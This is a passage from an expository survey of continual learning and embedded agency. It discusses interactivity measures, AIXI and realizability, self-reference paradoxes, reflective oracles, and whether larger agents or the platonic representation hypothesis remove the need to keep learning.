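The repeating behaviour scores highly because "copy the last 1,000 bits" is a short program once the past is available. But an agent could produce this behaviour by playing the same recording in a loop, scoring about 990 bits for every future stretch of 1,000 bits without ever responding to anything. The ten-step lever clock posed a similar puzzle for the DeepMind definition.

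### Measuring interactivity by prediction error

No algorithm can compute algorithmic complexity for every sequence. For finite automata an exhaustive search over programs can find it, but the search takes more computing power than the automaton has. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore replace program length with the agent's own prediction errors. The agent has a predictor $v$ that estimates the discounted sum of its future inputs and outputs. The predictor's error at each step is the difference between its previous estimate and a better one that uses the latest behaviour:

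$$\delta_{t}(\theta) = b_{t} + \gamma\, v(b_{t};\theta) - v(b_{t-1};\theta)$$

The estimate of interactivity uses two copies of the predictor. One stays frozen with its current parameters while the other keeps learning over the next $T$ steps. The estimate is the frozen copy's total squared error over those steps minus the learning copy's.

In a simple example, the predictor stores one number $w$, which starts at 0 and moves halfway toward each new output. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 makes it predict only the next output. If the agent outputs 1 four times, the frozen copy's squared errors add up to 4. The learning copy's errors are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and their squares add up to about 1.3, so interactivity is about 2.7. Once $w$ is very close to 1, both copies make almost no errors, and interactivity stays near zero until the agent does something new. If the agent instead alternates between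 1 and −1 over the four steps, the learning copy is always adjusting to the previous output. Its squared errors add up to about 6.7, so interactivity is about −2.7.

An agent that maximises interactivity therefore has to keep changing, but slowly enough for its predictor to keep up. Unlike the curious agent drawn to the television screen, it has no reason to watch noise, because learning doesn't reduce prediction errors on pure noise and interactivity there is no higher than zero on average.

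The two versions of interactivity give different values for the agent that loops a recording. If its predictor can learn the recording, then once it has, the frozen copy predicts the next 1,000 bits as well as the learning copy does, so the prediction-error version gives zero. The original definition still gives about 990 bits, because it compares a program that has the past with one that doesn't. The prediction-error version compares the current predictor, which already contains what it learned from the past, with the same predictor after more learning, so it measures how much the agent is about to learn.

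Lewandowski and colleagues describe the current predictor as a convenient choice for the frozen copy. If they had used an untrained predictor instead, the recording would score highly, as it does under the original definition. An agent could then learn the recording, stop learning, and keep its high score forever, so their result that agents should never stop learning depends on this choice.

### What the theorems assume

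Lewandowski and colleagues prove a theorem about each version. For the original definition, the highest interactivity an agent can reach lies between two quantities that grow with its capacity $C$:

$$\alpha\, C - O(1) \;<\; \max \mathbb{I}_T \;\le\; C + O(1)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fraction below 1, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the agent. The proof of the lower bound relies on an agent that stores part of its history and uses the rest of its capacity to simulate a smaller agent. The larger agent searches all possible futures of $T$ steps for the next output that gives the smaller agent the most interactivity. The looped recording suggests a simpler proof, since an agent with room for a longer recording scores higher without any search.

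The argument for the upper bound is that a sequence produced by an automaton can't be much more complex than the automaton. But an agent's behaviour includes its inputs, which come from the environment. Suppose an agent with one internal cell receives a signal that repeats the same million random bits. Its future behaviour has a complexity of about a million bits, and its past behaviour predicts nearly all of that. Its interactivity is therefore about a million bits, although it can remember only one. The upper bound holds if the agent produces everything it observes.

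The other theorem is that an agent that maximises the prediction-error version is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. Kumar, Lewandowski and two colleagues had proposed these two properties in 2024 as requirements for a simulator of a big world.

The proof has separate cases for when the predictor, the policy or the whole internal state stops changing. If the predictor stops learning, its two copies are identical, so interactivity is zero by definition.

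Lewandowski and colleagues argue that if the policy stops changing, the predictor could learn its behaviour completely, and interactivity would then fall. But the predictor may be too simple for this. For example, a fixed policy could alternate between outputting 1 for 100 steps and −1 for 100 steps. After every switch, the one-number predictor above would make new errors that it could then reduce, so the policy would earn some interactivity forever. A policy that keeps changing might earn more, but the proof doesn't establish that it always would.

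They also treat an automaton as having stopped learning when its internal state no longer changes. Such an automaton can't remember anything, including its last observation, so this part of the proof, like the Half-Moon experiment, shows only that memory is useful.

The theorem therefore shows less than the big world hypothesis might suggest. The agent has to keep learning because its objective rewards learning. Javed and Sutton argued that being smaller than the environment is enough to make tracking worthwhile in many problems with ordinary goals, such as predicting prices or winning games. The theorem does not rule out that an agent with an ordinary goal in a universal-local environment could find a good enough rule and stop learning.

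### An agent that observes only itself

The experiment has no external environment. The agent observes only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and its policy is a neural network that turns this list into the next action. The predictor is linear, meaning it multiplies the action by a table of weights, because linear predictors are more stable when they learn from one step at a time. Lewandowski and colleagues compare two kinds of policy network. One uses ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and are common in deep learning. The other has several layers but no ReLU units, so it is linear apart from a final rescaling of its output.

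At each step, the policy simulates its next ten actions. The algorithm scores the frozen and learning copies of the predictor on this sequence, then adjusts the policy's weights to increase the difference between their errors. This requires computing how each action would change what the predictor learns. The agent then takes one real action, and the real predictor learns from it.

The deep linear policy sustained interactivity, unlike the deep ReLU policy, whose actions showed no predictable structure. The linear policy's actions formed a slowly changing wave that a fixed linear function could predict over short stretches but not long ones, so the predictor had to keep learning. Deeper linear networks sustained much higher interactivity, though with more oscillation, while wider ones increased it only slightly.

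A deep linear network can't compute anything that a single layer of sufficient width couldn't, so the gain from depth can't come from representing a more complicated policy. Lewandowski and colleagues think the extra layers let the network change its linear function more quickly. This fits an objective that rewards adaptation, but a larger agent in a big world is usually expected to benefit from representing more of the world.

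Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that the ReLU networks may have failed because of loss of plasticity, the tendency of some networks to become worse at learning as they train. They also suggest that depth may have made training unstable. The networks had at most four layers, but computing the policy's update through ten simulated steps is like training a network 40 layers deep. The choice of predictor may also matter, because a linear predictor suits actions from a nearly linear policy better than those from a ReLU policy. A run with a nonlinear predictor would help to separate these explanations.

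The experiment doesn't include a simulated grid or an agent built out of cells, so it tests the objective more than the account of embedding. The test is appealing because the agent creates its own changing problem, so no data or hand-designed changes are needed. A better learner faces a harder task, as in self-play, where a program's opponent improves along with it. But agents are usually frozen for evaluation, which doesn't work here, and the experiment's creators acknowledge that tuning the learning settings fairly over a long run is an unsolved problem.

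### The interactivity thesis

Lewandowski and colleagues propose that interactivity measures "a capability for continually adaptive behaviour". They call this a thesis rather than a hypothesis because it is speculative and philosophical. In their view, an agent with low interactivity behaves either simply, which means its range of behaviour is narrow, or unpredictably, which means it isn't using its past.

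An agent's behaviour can also be simple because its situation is simple. A capable agent keeping a quiet room at 20 degrees would have low interactivity, as would a thermostat. The thesis is more plausible if it concerns the highest interactivity an agent can sustain when it tries. The looped recording remains a problem for the original definition because the recording scores highly without adapting. The prediction-error version handles the recording correctly, but it depends on the agent's own predictor. A weak predictor can leave more to learn, so a higher score needn't mean a more adaptive agent.

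They also speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity can learn any behaviour with equal or lower interactivity, including behaviour that maximises an ordinary reward. Their own experiment gives reason to doubt this. The deep linear policy outscored the ReLU policy because it was better at one kind of change, which may be weak evidence of what else it could learn. A purely linear network of any depth can't compute whether exactly one of two switches is on, although that rule takes very few bits to state and a small ReLU network can learn it.

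A more direct test would rank several learning algorithms by the interactivity they sustain and check whether the highest-ranked ones also do best on ordinary continual problems, such as tasks that switch without warning. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest using interactivity as an extra reward to encourage exploration. The agent would then no longer produce everything it observes, so it would have to learn a model of its environment or estimate interactivity directly.

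## Embedded agency: reasoners inside the world they model

The agents that Lewandowski and colleagues describe are part of the grid they act on, but their theory doesn't cover what such an agent should believe about the grid or about itself. Demski and Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), take up that question in *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of open problems. They argue that the best theories of rational agents assume an agent outside its world, and that nobody has an equally good theory for an agent inside it.

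### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant explain the difference with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to images. He can hold in his head a complete model of every game he might be playing, and is uncertain only about which one it is. He doesn't have to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

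Emmy, an embedded agent, is part of the world she is trying to change. No screen or controller separates her from it. She is smaller than her world and made of the same material, so she can study and alter herself as she can any other object. Her choice is also a fact about the world. Since she will take only one action, it is unclear what she is comparing when she picks the "best" one.

Demski and Garrabrant sort Emmy's difficulties into four overlapping areas. Decision theory concerns how she can compare actions when her own choice is part of the world. The study of embedded world-models concerns how she can model a world that contains her and is larger than she is. Robust delegation is the problem of building a more capable successor, or becoming one, without losing her goals. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping her own parts from working against her, for instance when a search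 for good solutions finds a program with a goal of its own.

### A world that doesn't fit in the agent's head

Their formal model of Alexei is AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. At step $k$ it chooses

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each $q$ is a program that might be the environment, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs it. A program counts only if it reproduces the given observations and rewards. A program of $\ell$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell}$, so one that is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. In the rest of the formula, the agent plans ahead to step $m$, averaging over what the environment might return and choosing the best action at each step.

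AIXI starts with every computable environment and discards those that its experience rules out. An embedded agent can't do this because it has no room to store even one complete description of its world. Realizability, the assumption that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, therefore fails.

A Bayesian agent still has one guarantee even when none of its hypotheses is true. If a hypothesis $h$ has prior weight $\pi(h)$ and gives the observed sequence $e$ the probability $h(e)$, the agent gives that sequence a probability of at least $\pi(h)\,h(e)$. The agent's total logarithmic loss therefore exceeds that of $h$ by at most $\log 1/\pi(h)$. For a hypothesis with a prior weight of one in a thousand, that is about 10 bits over the agent's entire life.

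A Bayesian agent can predict almost as well as its best hypothesis and still predict badly, because all its hypotheses may be bad. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 25 percent or 75 percent of the time, and starts with equal odds on each. Each head triples the odds in favour of 75 percent, and each tail divides them by three. After 100 tosses, heads and tails typically differ by about ten, so the agent favours one of the false hypotheses by about 59,000 to one. With more tosses the lead keeps changing, and the agent keeps switching from near-certainty in one to near-certainty in the other. Its total prediction loss stays within one bit of the better hypothesis's, but it loses about 0.2 bits more per toss than someone who knows the coin is fair.

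Demski and Garrabrant list such oscillation among the consequences of lacking realizability, along with badly calibrated probabilities and wrong conclusions about hidden causes. The known proofs that AIXI acts well, as opposed to predicting well, also assume realizability.

### The agent in its own model

A complete model of the world of Emmy, an embedded agent, would have to include a complete model of Emmy, which would be as big as she is. Suppose an agent has 1,000 bits of memory and the rest of its world has only ten. The whole world, including the agent, has $2^{1010}$ possible configurations and the agent has $2^{1000}$ states, so each agent state must correspond to an average of 1,024 configurations.

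A rough self-model takes up less room, but if it correctly predicts the agent's next action with certainty, the agent can't calculate the expected reward of any other action. Suppose an agent can take either a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill and cares only about money. If it is certain that it will take the \$10, the probability that it takes the \$5 is zero, so calculating its expected reward given that it takes the \$5 requires dividing zero by zero.

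An agent that reasons by proof can take \$5 when it could have taken \$10. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the \$5, I get $x$, and if I take the \$10, I get $y$", with $x$ greater than $y$. If it finds one, it takes the \$5, and otherwise it takes the \$10. Suppose it finds a proof with $x = 5$ and $y = 0$. It takes the \$5, which makes the statement true, because it does get \$5 and because logic counts any "if" statement as true when its condition is false. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, if a system can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, it can prove $P$. Such a proof therefore exists, and given enough time to search, the agent always takes the \$5.

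Making the agent slightly uncertain about its action avoids the division by zero but doesn't guarantee sensible expectations. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that almost always goes left. It thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It therefore expects going right to end badly, and keeps going left.

### Predicting an action and doing the opposite

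An agent can also falsify its own predictions. Suppose it has two buttons, and before each press it computes $p$, the probability that it will press the left one. If $p$ is at least one half, it presses the right button, and otherwise it presses the left. In both cases, the agent gave the button it presses a probability of at most one half. Its log loss is therefore at least one bit per press, no better than if it had given each button a probability of one half, and more data or memory can't reduce the loss below one bit.

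An outside observer who knows the rule and sees $p$ can predict every press correctly. The agent can't use this forecast itself, because if it replaces $p$ with the observer's probability, the rule makes that forecast wrong too. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road while the builders read the map and build something else. If someone always does the opposite of what a predictor announces, the predictor must either be wrong or keep its prediction secret, and an agent that acts on its own prediction can't keep it secret from itself.

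One practical reason to build an agent a little like this is to make it keep trying every action. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent that is too sure of its action should take a different one. If the threshold is 99 percent, the agent can never correctly be more than 99 percent sure of what it will do.

The contradiction disappears if the two-button agent tosses a fair coin when $p$ is exactly one half. One half is then the only correct forecast. Game theorists treat rock-paper-scissors in the same way. If both players choose each move with probability one third, neither can exploit the other, even knowing the other's strategy. But in this solution the players start with correct beliefs about each other, and Demski and Garrabrant want to know how agents could learn them.

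### Uncertainty about one's own calculations

Emmy might know the laws of her world exactly and still be unable to work out what follows from them. An agent in the Game of Life could store the rule and a small starting pattern, but the grid would usually advance several steps while the agent calculated one, so its predictions would come too late. Demski and Garrabrant call uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs logical uncertainty.

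Standard Bayesian theory does not allow for logical uncertainty, because a Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to everything that follows from what it knows. If such an agent knows its own program, it also knows its next action, which brings back the problem of the two bills. No computer can meet the Bayesian standard, because no computable assignment of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich logical system. This result is related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

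A computable reasoner must therefore hold beliefs that contradict one another, and someone who has calculated further can profit from them. Suppose an agent gives a mathematical claim a probability of 50 percent, and a rival has already proved it. For 50 cents, the agent will sell the rival a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. Even if the agent updates on each new proof, its beliefs can oscillate as they did with the fair coin, because none of its initial hypotheses was right. In 2016, Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed a weaker standard called logical induction. One of its ideas is to protect the agent only against bets that rely on quickly computable facts.

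### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses are environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that never decrease. AIXI's own choices cannot be approximated this way. AIXI picks the action with the highest expected reward, but when a program estimates the rewards of two actions, their ranking can reverse at any later time. The program could not raise its estimated probability that AIXI takes an action above zero until the ranking was certain, because it could never lower that estimate again, and the ranking may never become certain. AIXI is therefore missing from its own hypothesis class, and so is any environment that contains another AIXI.

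Adding an agent's best policy to the hypothesis class doesn't help, because the addition can change which policy is best. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for two players that model each other. Adding the first player's best policy to the second player's hypotheses changes the second player's beliefs, and so its best policy. That new policy may be missing from the first player's hypotheses, and adding it there changes the first player's policy again. A solution needs a class that already contains the ideal agents defined over it.

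*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) tests the most direct repair, called joint AIXI, in which AIXI's mixture of programs predicts the agent's actions along with everything else. In the simplest environment the paper considers, each reward repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the mixture never fully learns this, and the probability it gives to the correct reward keeps falling short of 1 by a fixed margin.

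The trouble arises partly because the mixture reserves some probability for the sequence stopping. If we rescale its predictions to add up to 1, it learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions are. Whether that holds for environments with randomness is an open problem. The harmful sequences are uncomputable and chosen by an adversary, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence itself.

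### An agent that its environment computes

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, avoid the question of what the agent should believe. They start from Russell's bounded optimality and Shane Legg's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's performance over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. They then move the agent into its environment in two stages.

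In the first stage, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code and memory, but a separate machine with unlimited power runs the code. No agent can then do as well as every other agent in every environment, because for any agent there is an environment that detects its code, never rewards it and rewards all other agents at every step. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence (2014)* describes a related result by the same researchers, that agents whose choices can't be predicted can get more reward than deterministic ones.

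In the second stage, the environment also runs the agent's code. If $\pi_t$ is the contents of the agent's part of the environment at step $t$, the best agent is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1}V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\,|\,\pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probability of each possible next state of the agent, $u$ is a utility between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$ add up to 1. Separate actions and observations no longer appear. The starting program $\pi_1$ may have at most $l$ bits, because otherwise the best one might be infinitely long. After the first step, only the environment limits the agent's size and computing time.

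Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart, and its utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may destroy it. Suppose the heart is a block of four live cells, which would last forever on an empty grid, and $\rho$ gives a 30 percent chance that a glider will destroy it after 20 steps. If only the first 100 steps count, all equally, the bare block scores $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.76$. If $l$ leaves room for a pattern that also deflects the glider, that pattern scores 1 and is the better agent.

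In Orseau and Ring's theory, the agent can die, be altered by its surroundings or drift away from its original cells. The theory needs no special rule for self-reference. Orseau and Ring calculate how well each possible starting program would perform and select the best one, which will reason about itself only as far as doing so improves its performance.

The calculation requires someone outside the environment who knows $\rho$ and can compare every program. There are about $10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits. As in bounded optimality, the computation needed to choose the program doesn't count against the agent's limits. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that we have little insight into $\rho$ for our universe. They also note that only whoever writes the first program makes a genuine choice, although the programmers are part of the environment too.

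Demski and Garrabrant object that this defines intelligence from the viewpoint of a kind of superintelligent designer, while an embedded agent can't step outside the universe to work out how to think. Wyeth and Hutter think the framework captures all the problems of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. In the example above, the best agent on an empty grid would be four cells that do nothing.

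Self-reference comes up again when an agent has to reason about its own future. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) summarises work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who consider Orseau and Ring's picture more realistic than the traditional one. They show, however, that an agent in this picture can put off an important task forever. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day. Each day it reasons that it doesn't need to press the button because its later self will, so it never does. If the agent tries to justify that trust with its own proofs, Löb's theorem is again an obstacle. According to Demski and Garrabrant, agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent.

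### One probability measure for the agent and its world

Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google and with Hutter among them, keep the agent's point of view. In AIXI, a hypothesis gives the probabilities of percepts, meaning observations and rewards, for any actions the agent might take. Here a hypothesis is a universe $\lambda$, a single probability measure that covers the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent's overall prediction $\rho$ is a weighted mixture of universes. After history $h$, it updates the weights on its own action $a$ just as it does on a percept:

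$$w(\lambda\,|\,h,a) = w(\lambda\,|\,h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\,|\,h)}{\rho(a\,|\,h)}$$

An agent's own choice thus becomes evidence about the world. Suppose it plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a program that is probably a copy of itself. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The agent assigns 40 percent to the players being copies that both cooperate, 40 percent to their being copies that both defect, and 5 percent to each of the four combinations of moves if they choose independently. If it cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability $0.45/0.5 = 0.9$, so it expects 2.7. If it defects, that probability is 0.1 and it expects 1.4. An agent that treats the other player's choice as independent of its own gives cooperation a probability of 0.5 either way, so it expects 1.5 from cooperating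 and 3 from defecting.

This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. Causal decision theorists object that the agent's choice doesn't influence the other player's, so the agent should ignore the connection when choosing. Meulemans and colleagues prefer the evidential version partly because it makes cooperation possible, and partly because current foundation models also estimate conditional probabilities.

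If the mixture gives some weight to the true universe, which includes the agent, the mixture's predictions of percepts and actions converge to the truth. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. To satisfy it, Meulemans and colleagues build on reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and two co-authors introduced in 2015. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, and it answers at random when a definite answer would cause a contradiction.

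Suppose the two-button agent's program asks the oracle whether its own probability of pressing the left button is above one half, then presses right if the answer is yes and left if it is no. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would answer yes and the agent would certainly press right. If it were below one half, the oracle would answer no and the agent would certainly press left. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly one half, where the oracle answers yes or no at random.

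Meulemans and colleagues also propose a new oracle, which answers questions about the mixture $\rho$ itself. Each hypothesis is a program that can consult this oracle, so an agent that plans with $\rho$ can be one of the hypotheses in $\rho$. They prove that a consistent oracle of this kind exists. Its drawbacks compared with the older kind are that all agents that use it must share the same prior, and that they can consult it only a limited number of times per action, which limits how many steps ahead they can plan.

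No computer can run either oracle exactly. Wyeth and Hutter point out that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, although it can't tell when they have. They consider the older approach excellent but see its unlimited computation as a serious limitation, which the new theory shares. Its agent weighs infinitely many universes, including every computable one, and never has to manage with a model smaller than its world. The theory makes the agent part of what it predicts, but it avoids Emmy's shortage of room by assuming the agent has enough.

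A milder form of the two-bills problem remains. The theory requires $\rho$ to give every possible history nonzero probability, so the agent never divides by zero. But the convergence theorem covers only the actions the agent takes. If the agent starts by believing that the \$10 bill is worthless and so always takes the \$5, the theorem does not ensure that it will learn otherwise.

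## Whether larger agents remove the problem

The ideal agent of Meulemans and colleagues has as much capacity as it needs. No real agent does, but engineers keep building larger ones, and a large enough agent might learn once from enough data and then stop learning. The big world hypothesis would then be true of today's machines but not of later, larger ones.

In his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) studies agents that must handle new tasks without practice. He assumes that nobody can fully simulate the real world, which he considers clearly true today, and asks whether it will stay true. He contrasts Javed and Sutton's view with the platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If that hypothesis holds, researchers could train agents in an ever richer simulator that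 came to match the world, and the agents would need no further training outside it. Jeen leaves the choice to the reader, though he expects the world to remain big in the short run and probably to get smaller in the long run.

### Compact solutions

A controller, like the thermostat, can stop learning if good behaviour is much simpler than the world. Jeen's experiments with heating and cooling include cases of this. He ran several controllers in three simulated buildings for a simulated year. One was a fixed rule of the kind found in most heating equipment. Another had trained for ten simulated years in the same building and settled on a policy. A third, Jeen's design, began with no data, explored for three hours and then updated its model of the building once a day.

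| Emissions over the year (tonnes of CO₂) | Fixed rule | Practised agent | Daily learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-use building, Athens | 68.1 | 45.5 | 46.7 |
| Office, Athens | 9.6 | 8.1 | 10.5 |
| Seminar centre, Denmark | 19.7 | 19.8 | 20.0 |

The practised agent, the daily learner and the fixed rule all kept the average temperature within the target range on at least 97 percent of days. The practised agent produced lower emissions than the daily learner in all three buildings, and the fixed rule did so in two. But the practised agent was tested in the same simulation it had trained in, and Jeen notes that an expert can take months to build an accurate simulation of one building.

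A large agent can also learn in advance how to adapt. In another experiment, Jeen trained agents to control simulated bodies with mass and damping at 0.5 or 1.5 times their usual values, then tested them at 1 and 2 times those values. With no further training, agents with a memory of recent events did much better than agents without one. This method needed training data from many agents that had explored widely under different conditions.

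The solution to a task can be much smaller than the task's environment. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) describes a version of the children's game of hot and cold in which an agent searches for a hidden goal on an infinite grid. The agent never sees its position, and after each move it learns only whether it got closer (warm) or farther away (cold). It needs only eight abstract states, one for each direction of movement, to reach the goal in near-optimal time.

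A cruder rule needs five. The agent goes up until a move is cold, then down until a move is cold, then takes one step back up, which puts it in the goal's row. It then goes right, or left if right is cold, until it arrives. This wastes at most six steps at any distance, so a goal 3 steps away takes at most 9 steps and a goal 1,000 steps away takes at most 1,006.

An agent that treats every history as different can't do this. After a finite time it has seen only finitely many histories, and infinitely many remain. Suppose its choices are within $\varepsilon$ of optimal after the histories it has seen and arbitrary after the rest. Mustakim and Lehnert prove that its loss in discounted reward is at most

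$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(d_{\text{seen}}\,\varepsilon\,\big(R_{\max}+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\big) + d_{\text{new}}\,V_{\max}\Big)$$

where $d_{\text{seen}}$ and $d_{\text{new}}$ are the shares of discounted time spent in seen and unseen histories, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $V_{\max}$ the largest possible return. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of at most 1 and perfect choices in familiar situations, one percent of time in unseen histories allows a loss of up to 1 out of a possible 10. At ten percent, the bound guarantees nothing.

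An agent that sorts all histories into a few abstract states can meet all of them during training. The main theorem of one analysis covers test tasks that start from places the agent never visited, and it divides the loss into an approximation error and an estimation error. According to that analysis, fewer abstract states improve performance on such tasks, and a small, finite number is necessary for generalising to more complex ones.

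This supports training an agent once, because the agent can finish learning even though the world is infinitely larger than it is. It gives less support to building larger agents, since the agent benefits here from a good summary. The theory also keeps the rules of movement, observation and reward the same and changes only the starting position. If the goal moves occasionally, the five-state rule still works, provided it also starts again whenever a move to the left is cold. As in the Half-Moon World, a fixed program with a little memory can follow a changing situation.

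### What Javed and Sutton object to

Javed and Sutton's opponents don't always hold the view attributed to them. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says the rest of the field believes that enough knowledge makes learning unnecessary. Javed makes a narrower objection, accepting any amount of training before release and objecting only that the model then stops learning.

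The interviewers suggest a more defensible position, that shared skills could stay in a model's weights while details about a particular user go into its context, the text it receives with each request. Javed agrees that context can hold some of this but thinks the weights must be able to change too. He gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. An agent that has only practised adapting to expected changes may not recover from losing something it always relied on.

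The interviewers also mention self-driving cars, which some companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replies that engineers compare the simulation with the road and correct it, probably many times, so people are doing the continual learning for the car. This is a good argument against training only once, but a weaker one against periodic retraining, which may be adequate wherever a company can afford the engineers. Sutton and Javed have a commercial interest in the question, since they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience.

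### Do large models converge on one picture of the world?

The platonic representation hypothesis is about more than compact solutions to particular tasks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) study how networks arrange data internally in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. A network turns each picture or sentence into a list of numbers, and items with similar lists count as near each other. To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues find each item's nearest neighbours in both and average the share of neighbours that the networks have in common. If the networks have four of the ten nearest neighbours in common for every picture, the score is 0.4.

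"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training goal and data. The models that did well on a wide range of new visual tasks represented images more similarly to one another than the weaker models did. The paper also compared vision models given pictures from Wikipedia with language models given the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of pictures. Language models that aligned better with a vision model also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

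Huh and colleagues offer three reasons for this convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so broader training leaves fewer options. Larger models can represent more functions, so they are more likely to include the best one and learn it. Deep networks also tend to learn simple functions that fit their data.

The first two reasons assume that the agent has enough capacity. With limited capacity, an agent given more tasks may have no representation that works for all of them. In the Half-Moon World, an agent can use one fixed number to predict black in one row or white in the other, but no fixed number works for both. Larger models converge on the best representation only if they can reach it, and Javed and Sutton doubt that they ever will. Convergence could also mean only that the models leave out the same things. Two maps that show only railway stations can agree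 on which stations are close together while both omit the streets.

Critics also dispute what the alignment scores mean. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reads the hypothesis more modestly, as a claim that models may come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their data, and warns that some of the alignment may come from random or spurious correlations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the idea of shared structure across models, but argues that representations can't converge to a statistical model of reality because such a model isn't itself a representation. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different sensors may limit convergence, because touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

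For reinforcement learning, the largest gap is that pictures and captions don't show what happens when an agent acts. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as largely unexplored for models that predict the results of actions. Huh and colleagues also found that vision models trained with text matched language models especially well, but that the match weakened after further training on a single classification task. An agent that adapts to its current surroundings may likewise move away from the shared representation, and doing so may be what makes it good at its task.

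### A test world that stays big

Testing whether size removes the need to keep learning requires problems that stay challenging as agents grow. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual benchmarks are unsuitable for this. In Permuted MNIST, for example, a network learns to read handwritten digits, then has to learn again each time researchers rearrange the pixels of every image according to a new pattern. Real change is usually more gradual. The images also come from a collection designed for training a network to convergence, so beyond a certain size extra capacity helps less and less. Tests of forgetting often reward an agent for remembering everything, even information it won't need.

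Their first requirement is that increasing capacity must always bring a substantial improvement. Let $\mathcal{L}(c)$ be the lowest long-run prediction error of any agent whose state holds at most $c$ nats of information about its history. A world is $k$-complex if

$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{c^k}\right)$$

which means that the error stays within constant multiples of $1/c^k$. If $k$ is 1, ten times the capacity cuts the error to about a tenth. If $k$ is 0.1, halving the error takes about 1,000 times the capacity.

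The earlier world with a single unseen coin fails this requirement. The four-level counter left an error of only 0.03 bits, and adding levels brings the error as close to zero as we like, while the state never holds more than about 1.6 bits. In a $k$-complex world, no finite agent reaches zero error and some larger agent always does better, but a designer can reduce the error to any chosen level above zero by building a large enough agent.

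The other requirement is that the best agent of any finite capacity never stops learning, so its state must keep taking in new information. Kumar and colleagues point out that being small doesn't guarantee this. If every part of the history is equally useful for predicting the future, an agent gains nothing by replacing old information with new.

The unseen coin illustrates this too. Suppose one agent remembers only the latest toss and so never stops updating, while another remembers only the first toss and stops updating after it. Any single toss is equally informative, so both agents have the same error of 0.21 bits per toss. If someone occasionally swapped the coin, the agent that remembers the latest toss would do better.

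The same example shows how Kumar and colleagues divide an agent's error into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-2}\underbrace{\mathbb{I}(X_{t+2:T};U_t\,|\,U_{t+1},X_{t+1})}_{\text{forgetting}} + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\underbrace{\mathbb{I}(X_{t+1:T};X_t\,|\,U_t)}_{\text{implasticity}}\right]$$

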